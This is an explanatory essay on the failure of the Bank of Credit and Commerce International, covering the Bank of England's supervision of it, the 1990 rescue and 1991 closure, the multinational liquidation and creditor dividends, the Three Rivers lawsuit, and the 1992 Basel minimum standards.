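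In December 1985 a team from the Bank of England spent a week at BCCI's offices, apparently its first such examination of the central treasury. One official wrote afterwards that he was "absolutely certain" the real head office was in Leadenhall Street, where Abedi, Naqvi and others managed $15 billion of assets. He called Luxembourg "an historic chapter" and Grand Cayman "a tax haven used as a booking centre". He concluded that the Bank of England was effectively BCCI's prime supervisor.

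The 1983 note to the Governor shows that the Bank of England had known where BCCI's headquarters were for at least two years before this memorandum. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee inferred from the memorandum that the Bank of England had not known until then. The visit confirmed the location first-hand but, despite a week spent inside the treasury, did not uncover the invented profits there.

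The same official proposed giving BCCI a British charter for its British branches, and later the status of a full bank, in return for moving its central staff out of London. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee saw this as an attempt to avoid responsibility. The arrangement would have benefited British depositors by giving them a properly supervised local bank, but it would also have moved the people who ran the other offices elsewhere, with no plan for who would supervise them there.

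BCCI moved its treasury from London to Abu Dhabi. Accounts conflict on the Bank of England's part in the move. A Treasury minister told the Commons that the Bank of England had insisted on it, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found only that the Bank did not object, and the House of Lords judgment records officials' concern that BCCI had not been candid about the decision. BCCI's auditors had identified heavy treasury losses without reporting them to the Bank of England. The creditors claimed that the Bank of England learned in May 1986 of losses of $285 million. That October, it decided not to revoke BCCI's licence because officials saw no immediate danger to depositors.

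### The college of supervisors

Luxembourg then told the Bank of England that it could no longer supervise the group on a consolidated basis. A senior British official replied in April 1987 that the Bank would have to be satisfied of BCCI's integrity, and that past experience made this difficult. In September the Board of Banking Supervision, a panel of mainly outside experts that advised the Bank, asked whether BCCI should take British deposits only through a British subsidiary. Its members had seen no obvious weakness in the group, but they were sceptical of "a large, shadowy and swift growing bank with no natural geographic base". They also asked whether a subsidiary would draw the Bank into responsibility for the whole group, and whether protecting British depositors should take priority over that concern.

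The authorities settled instead on a supervisory college, a standing group that would meet twice a year. Luxembourg had pressed for the college, although it considered this second best to consolidated supervision. It estimated that 98 per cent of BCCI's activities lay outside its jurisdiction, and no other authority would act as home supervisor. The members formed the college in 1987 and first met in Luxembourg in April 1988. Four BCCI officials and three Price Waterhouse partners attended the meeting.

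The meeting covered the loans that later proved worthless, including those to the Gokals and to the shareholders of CCAH, First American's parent company. Bingham found that the supervisors did not examine these loans in detail. They did not ask the managers when or how BCCI would reduce them, and they set no timetable.

In the spring of 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not paying even the interest on their loans, and that there were signs that BCCI had paid out money without its credit committee's prior approval. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any action, and Price Waterhouse approved the accounts again. Other discussions dealt with how much BCCI should set aside against its loans to heavily indebted countries, including $260 million in Nigeria, which was an ordinary problem for a bank in the 1980s and one that supervisors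 knew how to handle.

The lack of a lead authority largely explains this passivity. Every member could treat the overdue loans as a matter for the group's home supervisor, but that was Luxembourg, which had joined the college because it could not do that job. The college had no powers of its own. Only national authorities could revoke a licence or impose conditions, and nothing obliged them to act on what they heard at its meetings. Price Waterhouse may even have been reassured, since it had told the supervisors about the bad loans and none had objected.

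The membership was also incomplete. At the first meeting the supervisors considered inviting Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and perhaps the United States and some Middle Eastern countries. Naqvi objected that such a large college would be unmanageable and said BCCI would prefer a single consolidated supervisor. That was the right remedy, but he also wanted to keep American officials out. Luxembourg, in its note of the meeting, described CCAH as BCCI's stepping stone into the United States, and an American official in the room would have recognised at once that this contradicted the investors' assurances to the Federal Reserve.

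The Cayman supervisor, the home authority of BCCI Overseas, had joined the college by June 1990, when it attended a meeting. The college had therefore held at least its first meeting without that supervisor.

### Tampa and the auditors' warnings

In October 1988 American authorities arrested seven BCCI officials in Tampa, Florida, on charges of drug trafficking, money laundering and conspiracy. In January 1990 BCCI SA and BCCI Overseas pleaded guilty to money laundering and conspiracy, and prosecutors dropped the cocaine trafficking charges in return. On 30 January the Bank of England decided to let BCCI SA keep its authorisation.

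The plea raised the question of whether BCCI's managers were fit to run a bank, but it did not prove that BCCI was insolvent, because a bank can launder money and still be able to repay its depositors. The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992), a set of extracts, includes Bingham's view that the Bank of England had received mistaken advice from its own lawyers on whether it could revoke the licence. More generally, he thought the Bank had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act".

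The Bank of England had other warnings. Alistair Darling, an opposition MP, told the Commons that between 1986 and 1988 the Bank had received reports of fraud in London and, from the intelligence service MI6, of fraud in the Gulf. Bingham thought the Bank should have made sure somebody fully investigated such serious and apparently credible allegations. The police complaint petered out, and nobody pursued the report from the Gulf.

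Blackhurst's *'Deep Throat' started rout of BCCI* reports that in October 1989 a BCCI employee told Price Waterhouse about possible fraud and hidden holes in the accounts. Early in 1990 partners of the firm took their own doubts about the honesty of BCCI's managers to Roger Barnes, the Bank of England's head of banking supervision. The partners entered the building separately so that BCCI would not see them. Bingham was surprised that the meeting made so little impression on Barnes, and attributed this to "a rooted unwillingness to believe ill of BCCI". The auditors returned in March, but Barnes did not tell the Board of Banking Supervision about either visit because he thought it wrong to burden its members with mere suspicions. Bingham respected the motive but called the decision a misjudgement.

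### The rescue of April 1990

On 18 April 1990 Price Waterhouse told BCCI's directors that it could not sign the accounts for 1989. It reported to the Bank of England that BCCI had booked "false and deceitful" transactions in its Cayman company and other offshore banks, and that it could not yet say how far the fraud went. The Bank of England now knew that BCCI would probably collapse and that depositors would lose money unless someone rescued it. The judges disagreed about whether to dismiss the creditors' suit, but both sides accepted that the danger was real by then.

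Abu Dhabi's ruling family and government were the obvious rescuers, since they had billions at stake in BCCI. After urgent meetings in Abu Dhabi and Luxembourg, the parties agreed on several things:

- Abu Dhabi would put in $1.2 billion and guarantee BCCI's losses.
- Naqvi would resign as chief executive, and new managers would take over.
- BCCI would move its headquarters, senior staff and records from London to Abu Dhabi.

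Price Waterhouse then told the Bank of England and the Luxembourg supervisor about the uncertainties it knew of and about Abu Dhabi's promise of support. Both authorities agreed that BCCI could stay open, and the firm signed the accounts before the end of the month. How much of the promised money arrived, and what became of it, was still in dispute a decade later.

None of the parties told the public how bad BCCI's finances were. Anyone who opened an account after April 1990 was relying on financial statements that the auditors had at first refused to sign. The bank's owner had promised to cover its losses, but nobody had measured them. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Governor of the Bank of England, later defended the silence before a parliamentary committee. He said that a bank was either on the list of authorised institutions or off it, and that a hint of doubt from the Bank of England would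 be "the kiss of death".

The secrecy extended to other supervisors. That spring, the Federal Reserve asked the Bank of England about BCCI's loans against CCAH shares. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Bank of England withheld important information about the size of the loans to protect the rescue, and this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. A college that included the Federal Reserve would have made it harder to withhold the information, but could not have forced the Bank of England to share it.

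Moving the headquarters from London to Abu Dhabi did lasting damage. The Bank of England had wanted BCCI's management out of London for years, but it let the records leave too, just after learning that many of them were probably false and while Price Waterhouse was still trying to measure the fraud. After the closure, Abu Dhabi kept the documents and many of BCCI's senior staff out of reach of American investigators, who were still asking for access in 1992.

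### Three banks and a prosecutor

In early June 1990 the Luxembourg supervisor admitted that it could no longer supervise BCCI effectively, and gave the holding company and BCCI SA 12 to 15 months to leave the country. At the college's meeting on 19 June, the Cayman supervisor said that BCCI Overseas would have to leave too if BCCI SA did. Both home authorities were now trying to stop supervising the group, which needed a new legal home.

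BCCI and Abu Dhabi proposed to replace the group with three separate banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. The Bank of England tentatively agreed in late 1990 and early 1991. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called this "extraordinarily poor judgment", because dividing BCCI among several authorities had hidden the fraud. The plan had more merit than the committee allowed, since it would presumably have given the British business its own capital and charter, as Luxembourg had suggested in 1985 and the Board of Banking Supervision in 1987. But the three banks would have had the same owner, and supervisors would again have needed someone to check the dealings between them. Nobody yet knew what assets there were to divide.

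The cost of the rescue kept rising. In October 1990 Price Waterhouse called for an urgent investigation into how much support BCCI needed. Abu Dhabi sent the college a letter promising the level of support the firm had indicated, but the supervisors found the terms unacceptable. By December Abu Dhabi had prepared a revised package that satisfied the auditors. Later that month Price Waterhouse realised how much of the damage came from fraud by BCCI's managers.

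Meanwhile Robert Morgenthau, the District Attorney in Manhattan, was conducting a criminal investigation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee found that BCCI, Abu Dhabi, Price Waterhouse and the Bank of England all tried hard to keep the audit reports from him. He had obtained some of them by late 1990, and told the Federal Reserve about BCCI's huge loans secured on First American's shares. The Federal Reserve had approved the purchase of First American, but it learned who had paid for it from a local prosecutor rather than from the college or either of BCCI's home supervisors. It opened a formal investigation on 3 January 1991.

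### The Section 41 report and the closure

On 4 March 1991 the Bank of England commissioned Price Waterhouse to investigate malpractice at BCCI under section 41 of the Banking Act 1987. The firm delivered a draft on 22 June according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, or 24 June according to the House of Lords. The draft described large-scale fraud involving many people inside and outside the bank. Price Waterhouse never finalised the document, which became known as the Sandstorm report. The British government released most of it only in September 2011, after a five-year legal battle, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *Prem Sikka has blasted open the BCCI case*.

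Four days after receiving the draft, the Bank of England concluded that the reconstruction could not go ahead and that it had to close BCCI SA to protect depositors. On 5 July it asked a court to appoint a provisional liquidator, and authorities in other countries closed BCCI's offices too. The Bank of England gave Abu Dhabi no effective warning, although Abu Dhabi had provided BCCI with more cash as recently as May. The shareholders were furious. Bingham thought the Bank of England was right not to warn them, because its duty to depositors came before diplomacy.

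Leigh-Pemberton's evidence to Parliament that month shows how much the draft had changed his view. He said the 1990 reports had pointed to individual acts of fraud, and that Britain would have "rather fewer banks" if the Bank of England closed a bank whenever it found "an individual act or two". In the same month he called BCCI's culture "criminal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *BCCI Used U.S. Bank for Fraud, British Officials Claim*.

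### What Bingham and the Senate concluded

Bingham's report, published in October 1992, put the main blame on those who committed the fraud. He accepted that closing BCCI in July 1991 was appropriate, though not the only possible course. But he found that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long, had been slow to impose a suitable form of supervision, and had later left too much to the auditors. He thought the draft of June 1991 should not have been the "devastating surprise" it was. Price Waterhouse had not passed on its findings plainly enough, the majority shareholders had not disclosed everything they knew, and the Bank of England had "failed to recognise some of the pieces it had been given".

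The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that Bingham had found no bad faith, conspiracy or cover-up (Hansard, 1992). But the Senate report by Kerry and Brown found that the Bank of England had joined a plan with BCCI, Abu Dhabi and Price Waterhouse to keep the truth secret, and so had "inadvertently" become a partner in a cover-up. The report also credited Morgenthau with forcing the closure, arguing that without his investigation the Bank of England might well have gone ahead with the three banks and hoped for the best.

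Bingham is the better guide to what British officials knew and thought. He took evidence from more than 200 witnesses and saw the Bank of England's internal papers, whereas British authorities refused to share information with the American investigators. But he could not compel witnesses to appear, heard them in private, and relied heavily on notes made by the Bank of England and Price Waterhouse, the two organisations with the most to lose. The Senate report is stronger on what London did not tell American authorities. Its claim about Morgenthau is a guess about what British officials would otherwise have done. British officials commissioned the Section 41 report two months after the Federal Reserve opened its investigation, which fits the claim, but Price Waterhouse's discoveries in December would also explain that step.

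The House of Commons Treasury Committee had already criticised how long the Bank of England took to act, according to *House of Commons Report on BCCI Urges Regulatory Reforms* (International Enforcement Law Reporter, 1992). The Prime Minister, John Major, rejected such criticism, insisting that BCCI collapsed because of "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" and not poor regulation (*Mr Major's Comments on BCCI*, John Major Archive, 1993). Fraud explains why the money was missing, but not why BCCI could go on taking deposits for so long.

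### Blindness or unwillingness

One explanation for the delay is that no authority could see the whole of BCCI. This accounts well for the years before 1987, when BCCI still divided its audit, and helps to explain the Bank of England's optimism in 1990. The Bank did not take part in the committee through which Price Waterhouse and Abu Dhabi were investigating the fraud, although Price Waterhouse, and perhaps Abu Dhabi, thought it was broadly informed. If the Bank had secretly known everything, it would not have needed the Section 41 report and would hardly have changed course within four days of reading it.

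But several of the most important decisions did not depend on hidden information. In 1980 Bank of England officials could see that BCCI's main business was in Britain. In 1985 they rejected the lead role, and that December a colleague told them they effectively held it already. In 1989 they heard that major borrowers were not paying interest. In 1990 they had a written report of fraud when they let the records leave London and withheld information from the Federal Reserve. These facts fit the second explanation, that the Bank saw enough and chose not to act.

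The weakest of the Bank of England's three defences was that the evidence did not meet the legal test for closing a bank, given Bingham's opinion of its legal advice and its record elsewhere. In its defence, the Treasury minister told the Commons that over about six years it had revoked 17 authorisations, restricted 28 and pressed 18 institutions into surrendering theirs. These figures also show that the Bank of England could use its powers and had options short of closure. Lord Millett, who was sympathetic to the Bank of England, thought that restrictions on BCCI might have been the right course and that nobody had considered them.

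Any public warning would have caused a run and destroyed BCCI, and depositors would have lost money without any help from its owners. That danger justified secrecy while the parties arranged a rescue. Almost fifteen months of secrecy is much harder to justify, because new customers could deposit money during that time without knowing the risk.

The best defence of the delay is that the bank's owner, Abu Dhabi, was a rich government with billions at stake and had promised to cover the losses. Lord Millett argued that no responsible supervisor would close a bank while it had a reasonable prospect of rescue, and in April 1990 that prospect did look reasonable. Earlier closure might not have reduced the losses either. The minister pointed out that BCCI had once been larger, so more depositors might have suffered, and Bingham wrote that one could only speculate. The defence weakens over time,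 though, because each new report raised the amount Abu Dhabi would have to cover and made its open-ended promise less reliable.

The supervisors' unwillingness was not necessarily dishonest. The creditors had to prove bad faith because English law did not let them sue a supervisor for negligence. They dropped their case in 2005, and the trial judge cleared the Bank of England and its staff completely, according to the Bank of England (2006). The record is consistent with officials dreading responsibility for BCCI and continuing to hope that someone else would take it.

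That reluctance also helped keep them ignorant. Lord Millett observed that BCCI was effectively unsupervised, so the Bank of England never knew enough to justify either closing it or letting it continue. But the Bank of England could have found out more. The Banking Act 1987 had been in force since October of that year, and when the Bank of England finally used section 41, Price Waterhouse produced a draft in less than four months. An investigation that began in April 1990 would probably have taken longer, because the firm had already done much of the work by March 1991, but it could well have reported before the end of 1990. Investigators would also have started while the records were still in London.

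American officials made a similar choice. By the spring of 1991 the Federal Reserve understood that BCCI was deeply fraudulent. It was forcing the bank out of the United States but did not ask for its closure worldwide. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributed this partly to First American, which needed some $190 million from Abu Dhabi to survive. The Federal Reserve was responsible for American banks and their depositors, and it left the decision on the rest of BCCI to the Bank of England.

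## Who was repaid: liquidating BCCI under several countries' laws

After the authorities closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, liquidators had to find out what was left and divide it among the creditors, most of whom were depositors. No treaty set rules for liquidating a bank with offices in many countries. Each country applied its own insolvency law to the assets within its reach, so a depositor's recovery depended on where the account was and on how much money was missing. *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), by a Basel Committee study group, uses BCCI SA to compare the laws of Luxembourg, Britain and the United States.

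### One bank or a set of separate offices

Luxembourg and Britain followed the single-entity approach, in which the liquidator winds up the bank as one company and creditors of any office in the world can claim a share of the assets on equal terms. In theory the liquidator also collects the bank's assets worldwide, but he is likely to control only those in his own country and in countries that recognise his appointment.

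The United States treated an American branch of a foreign bank as if it were a separate company. This is a form of ring-fencing, in which local assets go to local creditors before anything goes to the rest of the institution. The American liquidator collected the branch's assets and everything else the bank owned in the United States, even if another office had booked it. The branch's creditors had first claim on these assets, and creditors of other offices could not claim at all. Any surplus went to the liquidator in the bank's home country. When an American bank failed, however, its liquidator under American law treated the bank and its foreign branches as a single entity.

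Suppose a bank with a British charter has taken deposits of 800 in London and 200 in New York, and fails with assets worth 500. If both countries use the single-entity approach, every depositor recovers 50 per cent. If the United States ring-fences the New York assets, how much each depositor recovers depends on where the assets are.

| Assets in New York | Assets in London | New York depositors recover | London depositors recover |
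|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 320 | 90% | 40% |
| 250 | 250 | 100% | 37.5% |
| 40 | 460 | 50% | 50% |

If New York holds 180, depositors there share it against claims of 200, which leaves 320 for the 800 that the bank owes in London. If it holds 250, New York pays its depositors in full and sends the remaining 50 to London. If it holds only 40, New York depositors get 20 per cent locally and then claim in London too. The English hotchpot rule counts what they have already received, so they get another 30 per cent, the same total as the London depositors. Ring-fencing helps local creditors when local assets are plentiful and does them little harm beyond delay when assets are scarce.

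A branch that takes deposits and passes the money to head office can easily run short of local assets, because its main asset is a claim on another part of the same bank, and insolvency laws tend not to recognise such claims. The Basel study group therefore suggested that host authorities might limit how much a branch of a bank whose soundness was in doubt could lend to the bank's other offices. It also warned that a host authority that demanded too much protection for the local branch could cause the bank's insolvency.

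The laws also differed in how they treated customers who had both a deposit and a loan. Suppose a customer had a deposit of 100 and a loan of 60, and the liquidation paid 40 per cent. English law set the loan against the deposit, leaving a claim of 40, on which the customer would receive 16. Luxembourg law generally did not allow this after a liquidation order, so the customer would repay the full 60 and receive 40 on the deposit, a net payment of 20. American law allowed it only if the deposit and loan were in the same currency and on the books of the same branch.

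The study group concluded that supervisors and banks would find it extremely hard to predict how all these laws would interact if a bank failed. It advised against basing supervision on how a liquidation was expected to turn out, and thought effective consolidated supervision by the home authority protected depositors better.

### One pool for the two main banks

BCCI SA and BCCI Overseas were separate companies, so even the single-entity approach would have produced two liquidations with different recoveries. The liquidators instead agreed to pool the assets and pay every accepted creditor the same percentage. The Grand Court of the Cayman Islands explained why in *Re BCCI (Overseas) Ltd* (2009): BCCI had mixed the two banks' affairs so thoroughly that working out what each one owned and owed would have been enormously expensive and slow, and might have been impossible. Pooling may have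 moved money from one bank's creditors to the other's, but the state of the records made it hard to tell in which direction.

Touche Ross, the accounting firm that supplied the British and Luxembourg liquidators, announced the plan in November 1991. The English and Cayman courts approved it in June 1992. The Luxembourg court first insisted on a ballot in which each creditor had one vote, whatever the size of the claim, and approved the plan on 22 October. Several creditors appealed in December.

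Many branches stayed outside the pool because local authorities had ring-fenced their assets. Where those assets did not cover the local debts, the creditors asked the main liquidation for a top-up. The Grand Court confirmed that they could claim one, reasoning that a branch was not a separate legal entity. The court also had to decide which exchange rate to use for what they had already received.

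Suppose BCCI owed a creditor local currency worth $100 when the liquidation began, and the local liquidator later paid 40 per cent of it. If the currency had halved in value by then, the payment was worth $20. The court told the liquidators to use the original exchange rate and count it as $40. In a pool that paid 86.5 per cent, the top-up would therefore be $46.50 instead of $66.50. The creditor bore the currency loss, but the chief justice thought any other rule would make creditors' treatment depend on arbitrary movements in exchange rates.

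### The American plea and forfeiture

In the United States, both prosecutors and creditors had claims on BCCI's assets. Of the three countries in the Basel study, only the United States allowed criminal proceedings to begin against a bank that was already insolvent. Its racketeering law let prosecutors seize the proceeds of crime even from innocent holders, so they could take assets that a liquidator would otherwise have distributed.

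On 29 July 1991 a New York grand jury indicted BCCI companies, Abedi and Naqvi for fraud, and the Federal Reserve imposed a $200 million penalty over the secret purchase of First American. A federal indictment followed in November. On 19 December prosecutors proposed a settlement of all three cases. The holding company, both main banks and ICIC Overseas pleaded guilty on 9 January 1992 and agreed to forfeit their American assets. The federal court accepted the agreement on 24 January and made a further forfeiture order on 31 January.

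The plea agreement divided the forfeited assets between two funds. One paid a $10 million fine in New York and served mainly to protect the US deposit insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, from possible losses. The other was for creditors worldwide who had not used BCCI for criminal purposes. Depositors abroad were therefore due a share of the American assets under the plea agreement rather than insolvency law. Because of the forfeiture, the study group could not say whether people would recover money they had sent to BCCI by mistake, after typing its account number instead of the intended recipient's.

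### Abu Dhabi's settlement and the final recovery

Touche Ross estimated in November 1991 that creditors would recover less than 10 cents on the dollar without outside help, and 30 to 40 cents if Abu Dhabi contributed. Under the first agreement, BCCI's companies would have given up their claims against Abu Dhabi in return for its cash. The terms had changed by the time the courts considered the settlement again in late 1994. *BCCI settlement moves to a climax as liquidation package firms up*, an article in the Middle East business magazine MEED, reports that the new version brought BCCI's branches in the United Arab Emirates into the pool and left creditors free to sue the majority shareholders.

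In *Current Developments in the BCCI Affair*, Mahmood (1995) put Abu Dhabi's initial payment at $1.55 billion and the number of creditors at about 250,000. The Independent reported that about 35,000 of them were in Britain, including some 30 local councils that had deposited £82 million. The Western Isles council in Scotland alone had lost £24 million.

Creditors waited more than five years for their first dividend, a payment to all creditors at the same percentage of their claims. The Independent reported that dividend. MEED's *BCCI creditors get payout of 1000 million* covers the second and third, MEES's *BCCI Liquidators Announce Fourth Dividend For Creditors* (2003) covers the fourth, and Cayman Compass' *BCCI liquidators announce fifth dividend* covers the fifth. The last figure comes from the Grand Court.

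| Date | Dividend | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Between 1997 and 2000 | about 21.5% | about 46% |
| 2000 | 14% | about 60% |
| Mid-2003 | 15% | 75% |
| December 2005 | 6% | 81% |
| By May 2009 | 5.5% | 86.5% |

In May 2009, the chief justice said the liquidation was in its final stages. The Cayman proceedings closed in March 2013 and the British ones in May, according to The National's *After 22 years, UAE branches of defunct BCCI finally liquidated*. The Luxembourg court closed its proceedings that summer.

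The recovery of 86.5 per cent was far better than anyone had expected, but it overstates what creditors got because the money came so late. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the payments were worth a little under 60 cents on the dollar in July 1991. The process had also cost $1.2 billion by 2003, according to a newspaper report from that year, *BCCI settlement costs top $1.2bn*. That was about a dollar for every five that creditors had received.

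How much creditors recovered also depended heavily on BCCI having a rich owner. Abu Dhabi contributed $2.2 billion, according to a liquidators' report cited by The National, or about a third of the $6.2 billion that creditors had received by the end of 2005. The liquidators also raised money by suing or settling with firms that had dealt with BCCI. They recovered $85 million from Bank of India over alleged fraudulent trading, as The Independent reported in *BCCI creditors get further $500m pay-out*.

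### The Hong Kong subsidiary

Customers of the Hong Kong bank did better. It was a subsidiary, so its creditors had first claim on its assets. The Hong Kong authorities put it into provisional liquidation on 17 July 1991 and tried to sell it. The sale fell through because liquidators elsewhere in the group made large claims that the buyer could not assess in time, and nobody would adequately guarantee the buyer against debts missing from the books. The court ordered the bank's liquidation on 2 March 1992.

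*Financial and Monetary Affairs*, a chapter of a Hong Kong government report, describes how the liquidator then put small creditors first. From September 1992 he paid in full the 30,000 creditors with claims of up to HK$100,000, who made up 85 per cent of all creditors. The others first received 41 per cent of their claims, and had received 83 per cent by January 1995, according to the official announcement, *Bank of Credit and Commerce HK Ltd announces 8th dividend to creditors* (1995). They had all their money back about six years after the closure. The liquidator's special manager then expected to add interest of 15 to 20 per cent, Yiu reported in *Liquidation of BCCIHK to reach end*.

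The government credited supervisors with ring-fencing the bank from the rest of BCCI while it was still open. It was praising its own officials, but the full repayment supports the claim. According to the South China Morning Post's *Liquidation success raises new BCCHK questions*, some creditors concluded that a bank that could repay everyone should never have gone into liquidation. They were probably right that it was solvent. But in 1991 nobody could rule out hidden debts, and the failed sale suggests that even a sound subsidiary had little chance of surviving under the BCCI name.

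### The suit against the Bank of England

In May 1993, more than 6,000 people who said they had deposited money at BCCI's British branches sued the Bank of England for about £550 million plus interest. The case was named after one claimant, Three Rivers District Council in Hertfordshire. The Banking Act 1987 made the Bank of England liable only for bad faith, so the claimants relied on European law and on misfeasance in public office, an English civil wrong that covers deliberate abuse of official power.

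The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the European claim in May 2000. The claimants had argued that a 1977 banking directive gave depositors a right to compensation if a supervisor failed to do its job. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, the Lords held that the directive required national supervisors to co-operate but did not impose a duty to supervise. It could achieve its aims without giving depositors rights of their own.

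The judges also defined misfeasance. In his speech of March 2001, Lord Hope listed what claimants such as BCCI's depositors had to prove (House of Lords):

1. A public officer used, or failed to use, an official power unlawfully.
2. The officer knew that this was unlawful and would probably cause loss, or knew that it was unlawful and chose to disregard a serious risk of loss.
3. The officer acted in bad faith, for which it is enough that he did not honestly believe his conduct was lawful.
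4. The claimants had a sufficient interest to sue.
5. The unlawful conduct caused their loss.

Under this test, an official is not liable for carelessly misreading the law, however large the losses, or for knowingly breaking it without seeing a serious risk to depositors. This made the claimants' case difficult for each period of BCCI's history. Even if the 1980 licence was unlawful, few officials could have expected BCCI to collapse then. By April 1990 they did foresee a collapse, but they hoped Abu Dhabi would rescue BCCI. The Bank of England also argued that BCCI's fraudsters had caused the losses, a point the judges left for the trial.

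Two lower courts had dismissed the case as hopeless, partly because Bingham had not found dishonesty. In March 2001 the House of Lords ruled three to two that the case should go to trial. The majority held that the lower courts should not have used Bingham's conclusions, because nobody had represented the depositors at his inquiry. Lord Steyn stressed that the ruling implied nothing about who would win.

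The trial opened on 13 January 2004. According to the Bank of England, the claimants' lawyer spoke for 86 days and its own lawyer for 119. The liquidators, who were running the case for the depositors, called no witnesses. They dropped the case unconditionally on 2 November 2005, while they were still cross-examining the Bank of England's second witness. Financial Regulation International reported in *BCCI closure but not without cost* that the head of the High Court's Chancery Division had decided that continuing was no longer in the creditors' interest.

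Mr Justice Tomlinson, the trial judge, found no basis for the allegations of dishonesty. In his April 2006 judgment, he called the case "a farce" that bore little relation to the one the House of Lords had allowed to proceed. *Judge condemns BCCI liquidators' case against Bank as 'a farce'* (Kollewe, 2006) reports that he also accused the liquidators' leading lawyer of "sustained rudeness". The Bank of England kept £73.6 million in costs plus £1.7 million in interest, as it announced in *BCCI Costs* (2006). The liquidators put their own costs at £38 million, according to the Birmingham Post's *Deloitte lawsuit over failed BCCI*. The lawsuit therefore cost creditors more than £110 million.

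### What the case implies for suing supervisors

The outcome cleared the Bank of England of dishonesty, but its immunity from negligence claims kept the court from deciding whether it had supervised BCCI competently. Warner, a newspaper columnist who thought the suit should never have been brought, wrote in *Jeremy Warner's Outlook* that the Bank could reasonably be accused of at least negligence.

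Limiting supervisors' liability to bad faith gives them an incentive not to investigate suspect banks. Liability depends on what officials actually knew, so an authority that investigates and then hesitates runs a greater legal risk than one that never investigates. Under a negligence rule, a court could ask what a competent supervisor would have found out.

But a negligence rule might discourage authorities from taking responsibility for a group like BCCI. The Bank of England refused the lead role in 1985 even though it faced no such liability. An authority that might have to pay for a foreign group's losses would have even more reason to refuse, or to close banks at the first sign of trouble. Taxpayers would also be insuring depositors against fraud by bankers. These are good reasons for immunity, at least where nobody has clearly assigned responsibility for the whole group.

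If supervisors have that immunity, something other than lawsuits has to hold them to account. Bingham delivered his report a year after his appointment, and the claimants based much of their case on it. Their suit lasted twelve years and ended before most of the officials they accused had given evidence.

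## The Basel standards of 1992 and the practical rules added in 1996

On 28 July 1992, a year after BCCI's closure, the Basel Committee responded with *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups*. It left the Concordat in place because members still thought its principles were sound and that the problem was how supervisors had applied them. The Committee rewrote some of those principles as four standards that the Group of Ten authorities "expect each other to observe". The standards had no more legal force than the Concordat, but they were more exact about what a host authority had to check before admitting a foreign bank and what it should do if the bank fell short.

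### The four standards

1. A home authority that "capably performs consolidated supervision" should supervise every international bank and banking group.
2. A bank should have the prior consent of both the host authority and its home authority before it sets up a branch or subsidiary abroad.
3. Home authorities should have the right to gather information from their banks' offices in other countries.
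4. A host authority that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank's local business or refuse to let it in.

Under the first standard, a home authority needed three abilities:

- It had to receive consolidated information on the group's worldwide business, satisfy itself that the information was reliable, through on-site examination or other means, and judge what it meant for the bank's soundness.
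- It had to be able to prevent company structures that undermined consolidated information or otherwise hindered supervision.
- It had to be able to stop the group from opening offices in particular countries.

The second ability went further than the Concordat, under which home authorities were to forbid unsupervised holding companies only where a bank stood above them in the group. Host authorities were to judge all three abilities by the home authority's legal powers, its usual practice and their own past dealings with it.

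A group can have more than one home authority. Suppose a group supervised from country A owns a bank chartered in country B, and that bank wants to open a branch in country C. The authority in C must make sure that the authority in B has consented, and the authority in B must make sure that the one in A has. BCCI had tiers of this kind, since its holding company was in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas was chartered in the Cayman Islands.

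Before consenting to a new office, the home and host authorities had to consider at least the group's capital and its ability to manage risk. The host had to pay particular attention to how much support the parent could give the office. Both authorities also had to consider whether the Concordat's division of supervisory work suited the case. The Committee had noticed that banks increasingly managed their business without regard to where their companies or head offices were. If either authority thought the usual division unsuitable, it had to consult the other so that they could agree explicitly on who was best placed to take primary responsibility. If an authority did nothing, the others could assume it accepted the Concordat's division.

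A bank might have a charter in Luxembourg but run its worldwide business from a branch in London. If neither authority raises the division of responsibilities, the Luxembourg authority is responsible for the bank's solvency and the London authority mainly for the branch's liquidity, and neither can later claim that this was unclear. The rule prevents supervisors from ending up with an arrangement that nobody chose. It does not cover cases where the authorities consult but fail to agree, and its default can leave the work with an authority that is unable to do it.

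The third standard made consent depend on an understanding between the two authorities that each could collect the information it needed from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. It did not give a host authority a matching right to examine a foreign bank's head office. The Committee decided that supervisors still had to exchange information case by case. It asked them only to commit to cooperating "on a best-efforts basis", especially in cases of documented fraud allegations.

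The heading of the fourth standard only permits a host to act, but the text beneath it is firmer. The host checks in turn for an understanding on information, the necessary consents and a capable home authority. If something is missing, it considers whether the home authority is "actively working" to put it right. The Committee made this allowance because some authorities needed new laws or procedures, but it set no deadline. If the home authority is unwilling or unable to begin, the host should keep the bank out. Alternatively, it may admit the bank under whatever restrictions it thinks necessary, but it must then accept responsibility for supervising the local offices itself, on a "stand-alone" consolidated basis.

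### BCCI under the four standards

If these standards had been in force while BCCI was expanding, the first should have stopped it in any country that applied them seriously. Luxembourg could not verify the accounts of a group that did nearly all its business elsewhere, and Luxembourg law left the holding company unsupervised. The Cayman supervisor was the home authority only for BCCI Overseas. Host supervisors could have seen this from the company chart alone, without evidence of fraud. GAO's *International Banking* (1994) notes that New York's supervisor turned BCCI away in 1976 because the bank lacked a suitable primary regulator.

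The Bank of England would have faced the same test in 1980. It would have had to either refuse to license BCCI's British branches or supervise the British business on a stand-alone basis, rather than license the branches and leave the rest to Luxembourg. The standards would probably have made the most difference at this point.

Yet the 1992 text would still have let an official avoid a confrontation. BCCI produced group accounts, and its auditors signed them. In 1985 Luxembourg had made BCCI commission a review of its treasury and had proposed a separate British company, and it later pressed for a supervisory college. A lenient host could have called these steps "actively working" towards compliance. The college began with only four members, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Spain and Luxembourg. GAO stresses that nobody had intended it to replace consolidated supervision, but the 1992 text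 would not have prevented a host from treating it as progress.

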